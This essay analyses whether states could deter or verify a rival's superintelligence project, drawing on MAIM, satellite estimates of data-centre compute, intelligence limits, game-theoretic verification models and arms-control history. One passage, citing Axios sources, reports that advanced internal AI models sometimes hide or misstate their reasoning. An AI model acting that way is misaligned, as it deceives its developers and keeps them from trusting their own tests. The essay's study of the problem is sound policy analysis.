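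In the first days of the US-Israeli war with Iran in 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another landed close enough to damage a third in Bahrain (Fortune, 2026). Amazon divides its data centres in the Emirates into three zones so that one can fail without the others. According to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*, the attack took two of them offline, and Iran confirmed that it had targeted Amazon's infrastructure. The Uptime Institute, which advises data-centre operators, called it the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of this size. Amazon warned that recovery would be "prolonged" (Bloomberg, *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain*, 2026).

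The strikes support the claim that data centres are easy to damage, but they are weak evidence about deterrence, because these sites provided general cloud services and were in small countries within easy range of Iran. China would have to strike from much farther away to hit data centres in Texas, and the United States could respond with nuclear weapons.

The number of targets is another obstacle. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr argue that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. A partial attack might achieve little. If a country's computing power doubles every year, destroying half of it sets the country back about one year, and its researchers keep what they have learned. An attacker could do more damage to a project that relied on a few very large sites, but the threat of attack gives developers a reason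 to spread their computing across more sites.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect attacks to become harder as states take AI more seriously. Even in wars between countries with strong cyber forces, cyberattacks have rarely caused severe, well-targeted damage. A frontier project could also use its own AI systems to find and fix weaknesses. If cyberattacks and covert sabotage were no longer possible, only missiles would be left. A government might then fire on a data centre because it wrongly thought its rival was training a decisive system there, and risk nuclear war.

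Hendrycks and Khoja want AI projects to remain vulnerable, and would treat heavy protection combined with a refusal to negotiate as a sign of hostile intent. Mazarr instead wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's projects, and to disperse, hide and defend their own so that an attack would probably fail. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) similarly argue for an AI sector that can withstand attacks.

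Protection has drawbacks too. Mueller notes that a state must pay for most of it in advance, and that it may achieve little if an attacker can find one weak point. It also leaves the commitment problem unsolved, since a rival has even more to fear from a project it cannot stop. Mazarr answers that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, so no single step will give one state dominance. If this is right, nobody has much reason to attack and protection can only help. If an intelligence explosion brings a sudden jump instead, protection would remove one of the few ways to slow the leader.

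### Retaliation and escalation

A state that suffers sabotage may strike back. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr fear that each side would study the other's AI development "with an intensity verging on paranoia", and that this could create a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja accept that bad intelligence and sudden breakthroughs could lead to war, but they blame the pursuit of superintelligence rather than MAIM. They think states would consider sabotage anyway, so it is better to discuss the rules beforehand. The RAND commentary calls the threat "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a bid for total dominance is more so.

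This is a good answer if both governments agree that a bid for dominance is under way, but they may not. If Beijing mistook a commercial race between American companies for a state project, Washington would treat sabotage as an unprovoked attack. Hendrycks and Khoja expect international norms to change as governments understand superintelligence better. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that this makes the scheme somewhat circular, because the main governments must already believe in MAIM for it to work. They also think that an unrestrained race would raise the risk of nuclear war, and cannot say whether deterrence would raise it more.

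Mueller observes that a government would find it hard to threaten convincing retaliation for sabotage that was limited or deniable. States may therefore use the lower steps of the escalation ladder freely, even though these do the least to deter. The higher steps would deter a determined rival, but mainly because they could start a war.

### Vague red lines

Deterrence usually requires a red line, a clearly stated limit that triggers a response if a state crosses it. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, finds that the proposal does not yet meet the standard conditions for deterrence. "AGI" would be a poor red line because people disagree about what it means. Hendrycks and Khoja agree, and suggest fully autonomous AI research as the red line instead.

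David Abecassis of MIRI argues that such research could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for a rival to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections have it taking months or years. They add that states could agree on an earlier limit if those projections prove wrong.

MAIM's supporters also deny that a red line has to be precise. American generals have indicated that the United States might respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on its infrastructure. Nobody knows exactly how destructive the attack would have to be, yet no rival has brought down the American power grid. That is a fair point about ambiguity, but a government can easily tell when its power grid has failed. It would find it much harder to tell when a foreign laboratory had automated the last part of its research, especially since laboratories are handing work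 over to AI gradually. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than they admit.

Brundage, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, suggests a clearer trigger. A coalition of states could threaten military action against anyone who broke agreed safety and security standards in a way that clearly endangered other countries. Potential targets would then know in advance what to avoid. But states would have to negotiate the standards first, whereas the simplest form of MAIM needs no treaty, which is part of its appeal.

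### Whether a stable balance exists

MAIM can have a stable equilibrium, although some critics say the prize for superintelligence is so large that states will always prefer to race or attack. Suppose state A loses 100 if B builds superintelligence. If A attacks B's project, it loses 20, mostly through the risk of war, and has an 80 per cent chance of success. A then expects to lose 40 by attacking (20 + 0.2 × 100) and 100 by waiting, so its threat is credible. If B would gain 100 from superintelligence and lose 50 from sabotage, it expects −20 from racing (0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 50), so it holds back and A has no need to attack.

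But the balance is easy to upset. If B would lose only 10 through sabotage, it expects to gain 12 from racing, so it races anyway. If B protects its project so well that an attack has less than a 20 per cent chance of success, A does better not to attack, so its threat is no longer credible.

The example also assumes that A knows whether B is racing. If A only suspects a secret project and would lose 20 by attacking, an attack is worthwhile when A thinks the probability of a project is above 25 per cent. If covert sabotage reduces that loss to 5, the threshold falls to about 6 per cent. Deniable methods that do the attacker little harm therefore tempt states to attack on slight suspicion. Once B expects sabotage whether or not it races, the threat gives it no reason to hold back.

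Hendrycks and Khoja think governments will not hurry to accept inspections without a strong reason, and they expect the threat of sabotage to provide one. Under that threat, a state that really is holding back would benefit from letting its rival check.

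## Whether a rival's progress can be seen in time

Until its rival agrees to inspections, a state has to rely on public sources, spies and national technical means (its own satellites, sensors and signals intelligence). These will usually reveal that a rival has a large AI project, but they are much less useful for judging how capable its models are. Even the people building the models may not know how near they are to superintelligence.

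### Data centres from above

A data centre turns almost all the electricity it uses into heat, and most AI data centres remove that heat with equipment outside the building. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the research organisation uses this equipment to estimate computing power. Its analysts look for cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, a combination that warehouses and factories lack. They count the cooling units and their fans, estimate how much heat these can remove, and use that to estimate the power available to the computers. At a Google site in Omaha with seven cooling towers, they estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW), almost exactly the figure in a permit. Epoch AI thinks that about 80 per cent of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

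The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for three of the largest known sites and one of the largest in China, the last from its *Huawei Horinger*. It expresses compute as the equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips.

| Site | Power for computers | Compute in H100 chips | H100 chips per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| **New Carlisle, Indiana (Amazon, for Anthropic)** | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 790 |
| **Colossus 2, Memphis (SpaceXAI)** | 946 MW | 1,112,000 | 1,180 |
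| **Abilene, Texas (Oracle, for OpenAI)** | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| **Horinger, Inner Mongolia (Huawei)** | 170 MW | 81,000 | 480 |

Power alone is a poor guide to compute. Horinger gets only about 40 per cent as much computing from each megawatt as Colossus 2, because Huawei's chips are less efficient. An analyst therefore also has to work out which chips a site contains, which satellite images don't show.

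In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate the site's compute. They excluded one zone because it had too few cooling towers for powerful AI chips, which left four buildings. One photograph showed what looked like water vapour above a cooling tower, and another showed coloured "ghosts" around the fans, a sign that they were turning. From such clues they concluded that three of the buildings were running. They then used estimates of Huawei's sales to infer which chips the company would have had when each building opened. Their 90 per cent interval for the site's compute is 36,000 to 141,000 H100 chips. That is precise enough to show that Horinger is far smaller than Colossus 2, but a rival could add tens of thousands of chips and stay within the interval.

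Satellites are also useful for checking what companies say. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares photographs of a data centre in the United Arab Emirates with its developer's announcements. In April 2025 the developer said the steel structures were complete, but a photograph from that month shows unfinished foundations. In Memphis, photographs from an aeroplane revealed 35 gas turbines at an xAI site that had permits for 15. The report finds satellite images much better for following construction than for finding unknown sites or judging what a finished data centre is doing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development (2025)* doubts that satellite images can distinguish AI data centres from other kinds, but says infrared images could show which ones are in use.

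National totals are much less certain than the figures for single sites. Epoch AI's database covered an estimated 46 per cent of the world's AI compute in early December 2026, but the true share could be anywhere from 30 to 79 per cent. Many sites below 100 MW are missing, and together they could hold a lot of compute. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, found that published estimates of China's total data-centre capacity differed by a factor of 15. Their own count is over 24 gigawatts in more than 1,000 facilities, including ones that do no AI work. They sell this data, so they have an interest in finding fault with other estimates, but a gap that large is hard to dismiss. Intelligence agencies presumably do better, since they have their own satellites. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that they can also search for secret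 projects through informants and intercepted communications.

### Algorithms and unreleased models

Jason Ross Arnold, the political scientist who wrote AI Frontiers' critique of MAIM, thinks governments could watch chips and data centres closely and still miss important progress. Better algorithms, new model architectures and more efficient use of data can improve AI without any new construction. His example is DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 after spending much less on it than American companies spent on their frontier models. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it surprised them.

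DeepSeek-R1 is weak evidence that rivals can hide their progress, because DeepSeek had published much of the underlying research during the previous year. It is better evidence that a government can overlook work done in the open. Governments also have many laboratories to watch. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories working on frontier models, often at several sites each, and more in allied European countries.

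A company can also keep its best model to itself. Mills (2026) reported for Axios, in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that Anthropic and OpenAI both have models far more powerful than any they have released. Her article draws on more than two dozen sources. The internal models are not yet superintelligent, but a rival that tested only the public ones would badly underestimate both companies.

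Mills also found that people at the two companies are debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. If they did, other governments would lose their most regular measure of American progress, and they might misinterpret the lack of releases. An observer in Beijing would find it hard to tell whether a company was withholding a model because it couldn't make it safe or because it wanted an advantage.

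Espionage and leaks can reveal part of a rival's progress. Hendrycks and Khoja rely on lax security at most laboratories, and Mills's article supports them, since its sources told a reporter about models the public had never seen. Companies also reveal hidden abilities when they publish results. For example, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Such clues show that a stronger model exists, but not how much stronger it is or what its developer is using it for.

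Arnold expects Chinese laboratories to be much harder to infiltrate than American ones, because they have close ties to a state with few limits on domestic surveillance. Leading Chinese companies increasingly publish their models for anyone to download and test, which helps American analysts, but they could stop once a model seemed important enough.

Spying can also make the rivalry worse. An agent who copies a laboratory's training methods to judge its progress could pass them to developers at home, and a government that catches the agent cannot know which was the main purpose. It will probably tighten security, which makes its progress harder for the rival to judge. Arnold adds that a state afraid of sabotage has a reason to spread false information that understates its progress.

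Even a perfect spy might not learn how close a project was to superintelligence. METR had Anthropic's cooperation and still could not be sure how much AI was speeding up the company's progress. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, finds good evidence that AI research is moving quickly towards full automation, but says that people understand much less about how much automation would speed up AI progress. According to Mills's sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or give a misleading account of it, so developers may not be able to fully trust their own tests, and neither could a foreign government that stole the results.

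### Missed breakthroughs and false alarms

A state that watches its rival can miss a real breakthrough or raise a false alarm. The United States would make the first mistake if its spies failed to notice a powerful new architecture in China. Arnold gives an example of the second, in which Washington sees China stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that it is surging ahead, when it is actually preparing a national cloud-computing service. If a government demands more evidence before it acts, it will raise fewer false alarms but miss more breakthroughs.

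Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, describe the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when the US Air Force thought the Soviet Union would have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the mistake by boasting that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". By 1961, when the US government learned the truth, the United States had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had four. This information came too late to prevent an arms race, and the American build-up continued, passing 1,000 missiles by 1965.

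The United States made the opposite mistake with Sputnik, the first satellite, which the Soviet Union launched in October 1957. President Eisenhower had underestimated Soviet progress and given the American programme low priority, and he sped it up after the launch. Other states also missed South Africa's progress towards nuclear weapons, but this did less harm. South Africa assembled its first weapon in 1979 and had six by 1990. Because other states did not know how far the programme had got, none raced to match it.

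None of these mistakes led to an attack, but a state that expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage might not wait to be sure. In *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, Bas and Coe (2016) model a state that watches a rival's nuclear programme imperfectly and, without a deal, waits to attack until a bomb seems imminent. Depending on chance, the rival may get the bomb by surprise, suspected progress may cause a crisis, or the state may start a "mistaken" preventive war.

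Mazarr doubts that intelligence about a rival's AI would be reliable enough to justify starting a war. Burdette and Demelash also think preventive war over AGI is unlikely, but they think a state would be more likely to attack to keep its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. If they are right, the most dangerous false alarm might be one that convinced the leading state it was about to lose its lead.

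### Why a partial view can be the most dangerous

Partial visibility can cause more attacks than either full visibility or none. In an earlier example, state A would lose 100 if B built superintelligence and 20 by attacking B's project, and an attack had an 80 per cent chance of success. A was therefore better off attacking if it put the chance that B was racing above 25 per cent. Suppose A initially puts that chance at 20 per cent and has a warning system that goes off 90 per cent of the time when B is racing and 30 per cent of the time when B is not.

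If the alarm sounds, the chance that B is racing rises to about 43 per cent, so A attacks. The table compares this with what A would do with no information or perfect information.

| What A can see | Chance that A attacks | Chance that A attacks a harmless project | Chance that A misses a real bid | A's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nothing** | 0% | 0% | 20% | 20 |
| **Part of B's work** | 42% | 24% | 2% | 14 |
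| **Everything** | 20% | 0% | 0% | 8 |

A is better off with a partial view than with none, so it has good reason to spy. But with a partial view, A is more than twice as likely to attack as with a full one, and more than half of its attacks would hit harmless projects. With no view, A refrains from attacking only while its general suspicion stays below 25 per cent. If a rumour or a hostile speech pushed its suspicion above that level, A would attack without any evidence about B's project.

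False alarms also weaken deterrence. In the same example, B would gain 100 from superintelligence and lose 50 if an attack succeeded. If A attacks whenever the alarm sounds, B expects to lose 8 by racing and 12 by holding back, because A may attack it by mistake. B would do better to hold back only if the false-alarm rate were below 20 per cent. Even with no false alarms, the system would have to catch more than 83 per cent of real bids to deter B.

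Emery-Xu and colleagues reach a related result without any attacks. They generalise Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which teams trade safety for speed. The race is always at least as dangerous when each state knows only its own ability as when no state knows even that. If states can also see their rival's ability, the race becomes safer, unless a small lead is very likely to decide it. Knowing only one's own ability is therefore the most dangerous case across much of the range they study. Real states are in something like this position, since they know more about their own laboratories than about their rival's.

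The exception is wider here than in the same researchers' 2022 paper, where full knowledge was more dangerous only if the smallest lead guaranteed victory. In the case they plot, full knowledge becomes more dangerous once a state has about a 95 per cent chance of winning with a lead equal to half the performance it would give up for complete safety. An intelligence explosion might make leads that valuable.

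### How much warning there would be

New data centres give a rival a year or more of warning. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. *We Visited China's Stargate in Inner Mongolia* (Tan, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, 2026) describes a campus planned for up to 800 MW, where builders delivered the first 120 MW within a year.

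However, an intelligence explosion might not need new buildings. A company could start one in existing data centres by moving chips from serving customers to running automated researchers. The buildings would still give off heat, so satellite images would show little difference. The useful warning time would then be the length of the explosion minus the time a rival needed to notice it, confirm it and respond.

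Suppose a government needs two months to notice that a foreign laboratory has automated its research, a month to confirm it and another month to act. If the explosion takes a year, the government has eight months to spare, but if it takes four months, there is no time left. If it takes days or weeks, as Abecassis fears, the government finds out only afterwards. Deterrence would therefore have time to work in only part of the range of months to years that Hendrycks and Khoja expect. For comparison, Cottier and Bye published their estimate of Horinger's compute about 12 weeks after one of the satellite photographs they used. Intelligence agencies can work faster, but automated research is much harder to see than a cooling tower.

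A government that expected a short intelligence explosion would have to act on earlier and weaker signs, which would mean more false alarms. Its rival would know this, which could lead to the spiral Arnold describes, in which each side thinks the other is about to attack and so considers attacking first. States could gain time by agreeing to limit something satellites can see, such as new data centres, instead of waiting for signs of automated research. But such a limit would also block much harmless computing, and it would not cover the chips each side already had.

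## How much verification is enough

Inspectors could learn things that satellites and spies miss, but they could also overlook a violation, so governments have to decide how much doubt they will accept. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to enforce a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Inspections were needed because seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but inspectors might also spy. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept, and that neither came from a technical expert. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

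### Detecting a violation in time to respond

American officials call verification effective if it would detect a militarily significant violation early enough for them to respond. The Arms Control Association, a Washington research group, similarly wants each party to be able to detect such a violation "in a timely manner before security is jeopardized".

In *Verification and the New START Treaty* (2010), Paula DeSutter, who ran the State Department's verification work from 2002 to 2009, explains how officials judge whether verification is good enough. They first compare the agreement's limits, and how clearly it states them, with their ability to detect cheating. They then consider the other side's record, the harm that cheating could do and how hard it would be to respond. They also consider the risk of breakout, in which a state breaks or leaves an agreement and reaches the forbidden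 capability before others can respond. The same inspections might therefore be good enough for an agreement with Britain but not for one with North Korea.

Whether a violation is significant depends on how much it could change the balance of power. Coe and Vaynman (2019) note in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few hidden weapons matter less to a state that already has a hundred. A ban on superintelligence is closer to a limit of zero, since one secret project might be enough to defeat the other side. Governments could still overlook a late report or a slightly oversized training run, but they would need a measurable limit, and Daley expects disputes over any limit on compute. For example, a developer could split a run among several firms or countries. Better algorithms could make a permitted run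 dangerous, and a finished model can gain abilities without more training by using more compute for each answer.

How soon monitors must detect a secret project depends on how long the project takes. Daley writes that detecting a forbidden run after the developer has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning". Suppose monitors have a 20 per cent chance of finding the project in any month, and their government needs two months to respond. If the project takes a year, they have ten months to find it in time and an 89 per cent chance of doing so. If it takes four months, they have two months and a 36 per cent chance.

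The response to a violation must also remove the violator's gain. A state can respond to a rival's extra missiles by building more of its own. If superintelligence gives its owner a decisive advantage, there may be no effective response once a project succeeds, so other states would have to stop the project or catch up before then.

### What a clean inspection report is worth

Suppose a government thinks its rival is equally likely to keep an agreement or to cheat. Inspectors detect cheating with probability *d* and never make false accusations. An honest rival always gets a clean report, while a cheating one gets it with probability 1 − *d*. If the inspectors find nothing, the probability that the rival is keeping the agreement rises from 50 per cent to 1/(2 − *d*). It rises to 67 per cent if the inspectors would catch half of all cheating. For it to reach 80 per cent, they would have to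 catch 75 per cent.

A more suspicious government needs better inspections. The table shows what *d* has to be for several levels of required trust.

| Required trust | Trust before inspection: 50% | Trust before inspection: 20% | Trust before inspection: 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **11%** | No inspection needed | No inspection needed | 58% |
| **50%** | No inspection needed | 75% | 95% |
| **80%** | 75% | 94% | 99% |
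| **90%** | 89% | 97% | 99.4% |

These figures have to cover every way of cheating. Suppose inspectors would catch 95 per cent of cheating at the sites they visit but only 20 per cent at secret sites. A sensible cheat would use a secret site, so a clean report would raise trust only from 50 to 56 per cent, however thorough the visits were.

Real inspectors also raise false alarms. If they wrongly accuse one honest state in ten, they have to catch 77.5 per cent of cheating, instead of 75 per cent, for a clean report to raise trust from 50 to 80 per cent. That increase is small, but false alarms do more harm to honest states. With one inspection a year, an honest state would have a 41 per cent chance of being falsely accused at least once within five years. Coe and Vaynman note that frequent false alarms make an agreement harder to sustain, because a state may be punished even if it complies.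 Inspectors therefore need a way to investigate an alarm before either government abandons the agreement.

### When imperfect verification is enough

Katzke and Futerman argue that verification of a ban on superintelligence could be far from perfect, and might be needed mainly to create some initial trust, which would grow as each state saw the other keep the agreement. Under the payoffs in their table, a government needs to be only 11 per cent confident that its rival will comply. A government that started at 50 per cent would need no inspections, and one that started at 5 per cent would need only mediocre ones. But in their example of an American government close to building superintelligence, the required confidence is 90 per cent. That government is already 80 per cent confident that China will hold back, so inspectors would have to catch about 56 per cent of cheating. If it started at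 50 per cent, they would have to catch 89 per cent.

Trust may also grow more slowly than hoped. If inspectors have a 50 per cent chance of catching a cheat on each visit, and the visits are independent, two clean reports raise trust from 50 to 80 per cent. But if a secret site missed on the first visit would be missed on the second for the same reason, the second report adds almost nothing, and trust stays near the 67 per cent it reached after the first.

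A large gain from racing alone is a more serious problem, because it can create a prisoner's dilemma, in which a state prefers to race even if verification shows that its rival is holding back. Verification can still help by making the state expect its own cheating to fail. In the RAND example with a shared cost of 10, a country expects 60 if both hold back, 74 if it races alone and 50 if both race. If its rival has a probability *d* of detecting the cheating in time to race too, cheating is worth 74 − 24*d*, which is less than the 60 from holding back when *d* is above about 58 per cent.

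Imperfect verification can therefore support restraint even in some prisoner's dilemmas, so Katzke and Futerman's claim is stronger in one respect than their own argument for it. But the required chance of detection rises with the gain from racing. If coming second is worth −100 instead of 20, because the loser expects to be at the winner's mercy, *d* has to be above 83 per cent. Monitors with an 89 per cent chance of finding a year-long project in time could meet that standard. If the project took four months, they would fall far short of both that standard and the 58 per cent one.

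### The transparency-security trade-off

Governments could try to solve these problems with more thorough inspections, but an inspector who sees enough to prove compliance may also learn how to harm the inspected state. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency-security trade-off and think it is the main reason arms control is so rare.

In their model, one state might secretly arm while another watches. An agreement spares both of them the cost of an arms race or a war. Call this saving *S*. The watching state can use it to reward restraint. In each period, a cheat pays *k* to arm and succeeds with probability *λ*. Success is worth *G* more to it than being caught. The watching state learns of the cheating if it succeeds, and otherwise detects it with probability *τ*. If both states value the future as much as the present, the watching state can deter cheating when

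(*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)) × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*.

The left side is the reward that a cheat expects to lose, and the right side is what it expects to gain. Suppose *S* is 50, *k* is 2 and *G* is 200. If a cheat has a 10 per cent chance of success in each period, *τ* has to be at least 29 per cent. If that chance doubles to 20 per cent, *τ* has to be at least 70 per cent, so a state that can break out quickly needs much closer monitoring.

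However, closer inspection may also reveal a state's weaknesses. Beyond some level of openness, the inspecting state would gain more by exploiting what it learned than by keeping the agreement. If inspections must catch 70 per cent of cheating, but inspections that catch 50 per cent already reveal that much, no agreement is possible, even though both states would prefer one to an arms race.

Coe and Vaynman find that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, an agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because the other state would learn of cheating soon enough to respond much as it would have without an agreement. This is less reassuring for superintelligence, because a state that had closed its own project might need months to restart it, and the delay would leave it worse off than if it had never stopped.

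Their most striking evidence comes from Iraq. The government had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them after sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspectors, and Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein did this to protect himself. The United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. His palaces were big enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The office that concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. Senior American officials took his obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

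Coe and Vaynman conclude that the war would not have happened without this trade-off. No one can establish that, but recordings of Saddam's meetings do show his officials discussing whether inspections threatened the regime. The problem also arose between governments that were not trying to overthrow each other. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of land and air forces partly because they would reveal how low its military stocks had fallen. But the great powers did agree to limit large warships, which spies could count.

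Inspectors of an AI data centre might learn how quickly a state could bring more computing power into use, where its bottlenecks were and which sites did national-security work. A rival planning sabotage would want the same information. Daley adds that better AI would help inspectors find forbidden training runs, but would also help them infer secrets from harmless-looking records. A state might then release less data, which would make its rival less certain and more likely to demand further access.

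Governments could let a neutral body inspect both sides and report only whether each complied. But each side would have to trust that body to report violations and keep out spies, and the CIA infiltrated the inspections in Iraq. Daley wants monitoring systems that let the inspected state check exactly what information leaves its sites. He admits that nobody has shown such systems can work against a hostile state.

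### Whether superintelligence is easy to separate from ordinary AI

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, explain why the trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. One factor is distinguishability, or how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones. When they look alike, inspectors need more access. The other is integration, or how widely and deeply a country's armed forces and economy use the technology. The more they use it, the more unrelated secrets an inspector is likely to see. A missile silo is easy to recognise and has no civilian use, but a fermenter, as Daley notes, can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, often in a factory full of commercial secrets.

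In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe (2025) place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses look almost the same and both are widespread. They therefore reject the popular idea of an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites. Inspecting a nuclear power plant exposes few secrets about the rest of a country's armed forces, but inspectors of a leading AI model might need to see its algorithms, its training data and how the government uses it.

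Katzke and Futerman agree that states could not control AI in general, but think superintelligence is different. In 2024 they expected a superintelligence project to need the largest data centres, which would distinguish it from most civilian AI. No economy would depend on superintelligence until somebody built it, and states could protect secrets by training models and running military AI in separate buildings. They concede that control would be harder if developers learned to spread training across many sites or use much less compute.

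No one uses superintelligence yet, so a ban would not take it away from anyone. But inspectors would have to examine the chips, data centres and laboratories that might produce it, and these already do much other work. The large American sites in Indiana, Memphis and Texas all serve companies that sell AI to the public. Daley notes that a single cluster of chips may also serve intelligence agencies and the armed forces. Putting different kinds of work in separate buildings would help, but companies could no longer move work freely between them.

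A limit on large training runs is easier to verify than a ban on automated AI research. Large new runs are still fairly easy to distinguish from ordinary chip use because they need so many chips working together. Automated research is much harder to distinguish because it can run on the chips that serve customers. Verifying either rule would require inspections of places that hold commercial and military secrets.

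Governments can also make military uses of a technology easier to distinguish from civilian ones. In the 1960s, American and Soviet nuclear missiles and space rockets had similar launch sites. By the 1970s, both countries had put their missiles in hardened underground silos to protect them, while space rockets stayed above ground. Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would give military AI distinct hardware, isolated networks or technical markers. Companies might join to win government contracts and avoid exclusion from valuable markets.

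This could make limits on AI weapons easier to verify, but it would do little to prevent a company from building superintelligence as a civilian product. Vaynman and Volpe also assume that no country will get far enough ahead to reshape the international order. A government that shared this assumption would have much less reason to race.

### What happens after detection

Fred Iklé, who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, argued in a 1960 RAND study, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, that the risk of detection would not deter a state unless it expected the consequences to outweigh its gains. He followed it in 1961 with an article titled "After Detection—What?"

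Iklé distinguished between responses to cheating that restore the military situation to what it would have been without the agreement and responses that go further. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, quotes his description of how a cheat would see the first kind: "heads you lose, tails we're even". The cheat gains if it isn't caught, and otherwise ends up no worse off than if there had been no agreement. Iklé thought tougher responses would deter better, but the injured state would have to spend more on defence and risk a more intense arms race.

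In the RAND example, how reliable detection must be depends on the response to cheating. If the only response is a renewed race, the chance of detecting cheating in time must exceed 58 per cent to deter it. If the response also lowers the cheater's payoff by another 20, the threshold falls to 32 per cent. But if a potential cheater expects its rival to respond to only half of the violations it detects, and only by racing, even perfect detection is not enough.

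Past responses to violations give a cheat some reason to hope it will escape punishment. Ifft (2014), in *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions*, calls responses "probably the weakest aspect" of verification and cites North Korea, Iraq and Iran. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, complains that Washington avoids acting on violations to protect the negotiating process. But the United States did take countermeasures in 2023, when Russia stopped meeting many of its obligations under the New START nuclear treaty, according to the State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations...* (2023). Roberts finds that countries are often unwilling to help punish a violation that does not threaten them. A secret superintelligence project might threaten nearly everyone, but other governments would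 have to believe the evidence before they helped punish it.

Katzke and Futerman expect little need for enforcement. They argue that a rational state would have no reason to cheat if it expected its rival to hold back, and that the prospect of war might be enough to deter cheating. This follows if both governments face a trust dilemma and know it. The argument does not hold for a government that values winning more than it fears catastrophe, or that has lost confidence in its rival.

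Daley suggests that states agree in advance on graduated penalties, such as extra inspections followed by loss of access to each other's markets. These could work against an early violation, but a state within weeks of superintelligence might accept any commercial loss. Its rival would then have to consider sabotage or an attack, with the same risk of war as under MAIM, though an agreed limit would make it clearer what had provoked the response.

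A state could instead threaten to restart its own project. To make the threat believable, it would have to keep its chips and researchers ready, but that would also shorten the time it would need to break out. Its rival would then want even closer inspections.

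## What inspectors found and missed in past arms agreements

Governments first tried to agree on inspections for a potentially decisive weapon in 1946, when only the United States had the atomic bomb. They failed, but over the next 65 years they signed agreements on missiles, nuclear material, germs and poison gas. States broke several of these agreements, and inspectors, satellites and spies took very different amounts of time to detect the violations.

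### The Baruch Plan

On 14 June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented the US proposal to the UN Atomic Energy Commission. An international authority would control the world's uranium and run every plant that could produce dangerous amounts of bomb material. In his speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he argued that this would make inspection easier. An inspector who found anyone else running such a plant would not have to work out whether its purpose was peaceful, because only the authority could lawfully run one.

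Baruch also wanted swift punishment for violators. An earlier American draft had left out penalties to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union, according to OSTI, the US Energy Department's information office. Baruch insisted on them, and said no member of the Security Council should be able to veto them, because there would be too little time to argue. He thought another country might need several years to build a bomb from scratch, but only 12 months if it seized one of the authority's plants, or less if it had also prepared in secret.

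The two sides disagreed about whether controls or disarmament should come first. Under Baruch's plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had only after the control system was working. Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a convention to ban the weapons. *The Manhattan Project*, an official American history, describes the Soviet position as a ban before any meaningful negotiation, and finds that neither side changed its position in the next six months. Either order left one side exposed. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and uranium deposits to foreigners while the United States still had bombs, or the United States would have had to give up its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviets were building their own.

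A better sequence might not have saved the plan. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes documents from Stalin's files which show that he approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies in November 1946, after one of the Soviet delegation's scientists warned that the country seemed to oppose verification altogether. But the inspectors would have worked within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and in August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. Gromyko said 40 years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. When the commission voted in December, ten members supported Baruch's proposals and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then kept the plan from taking effect.

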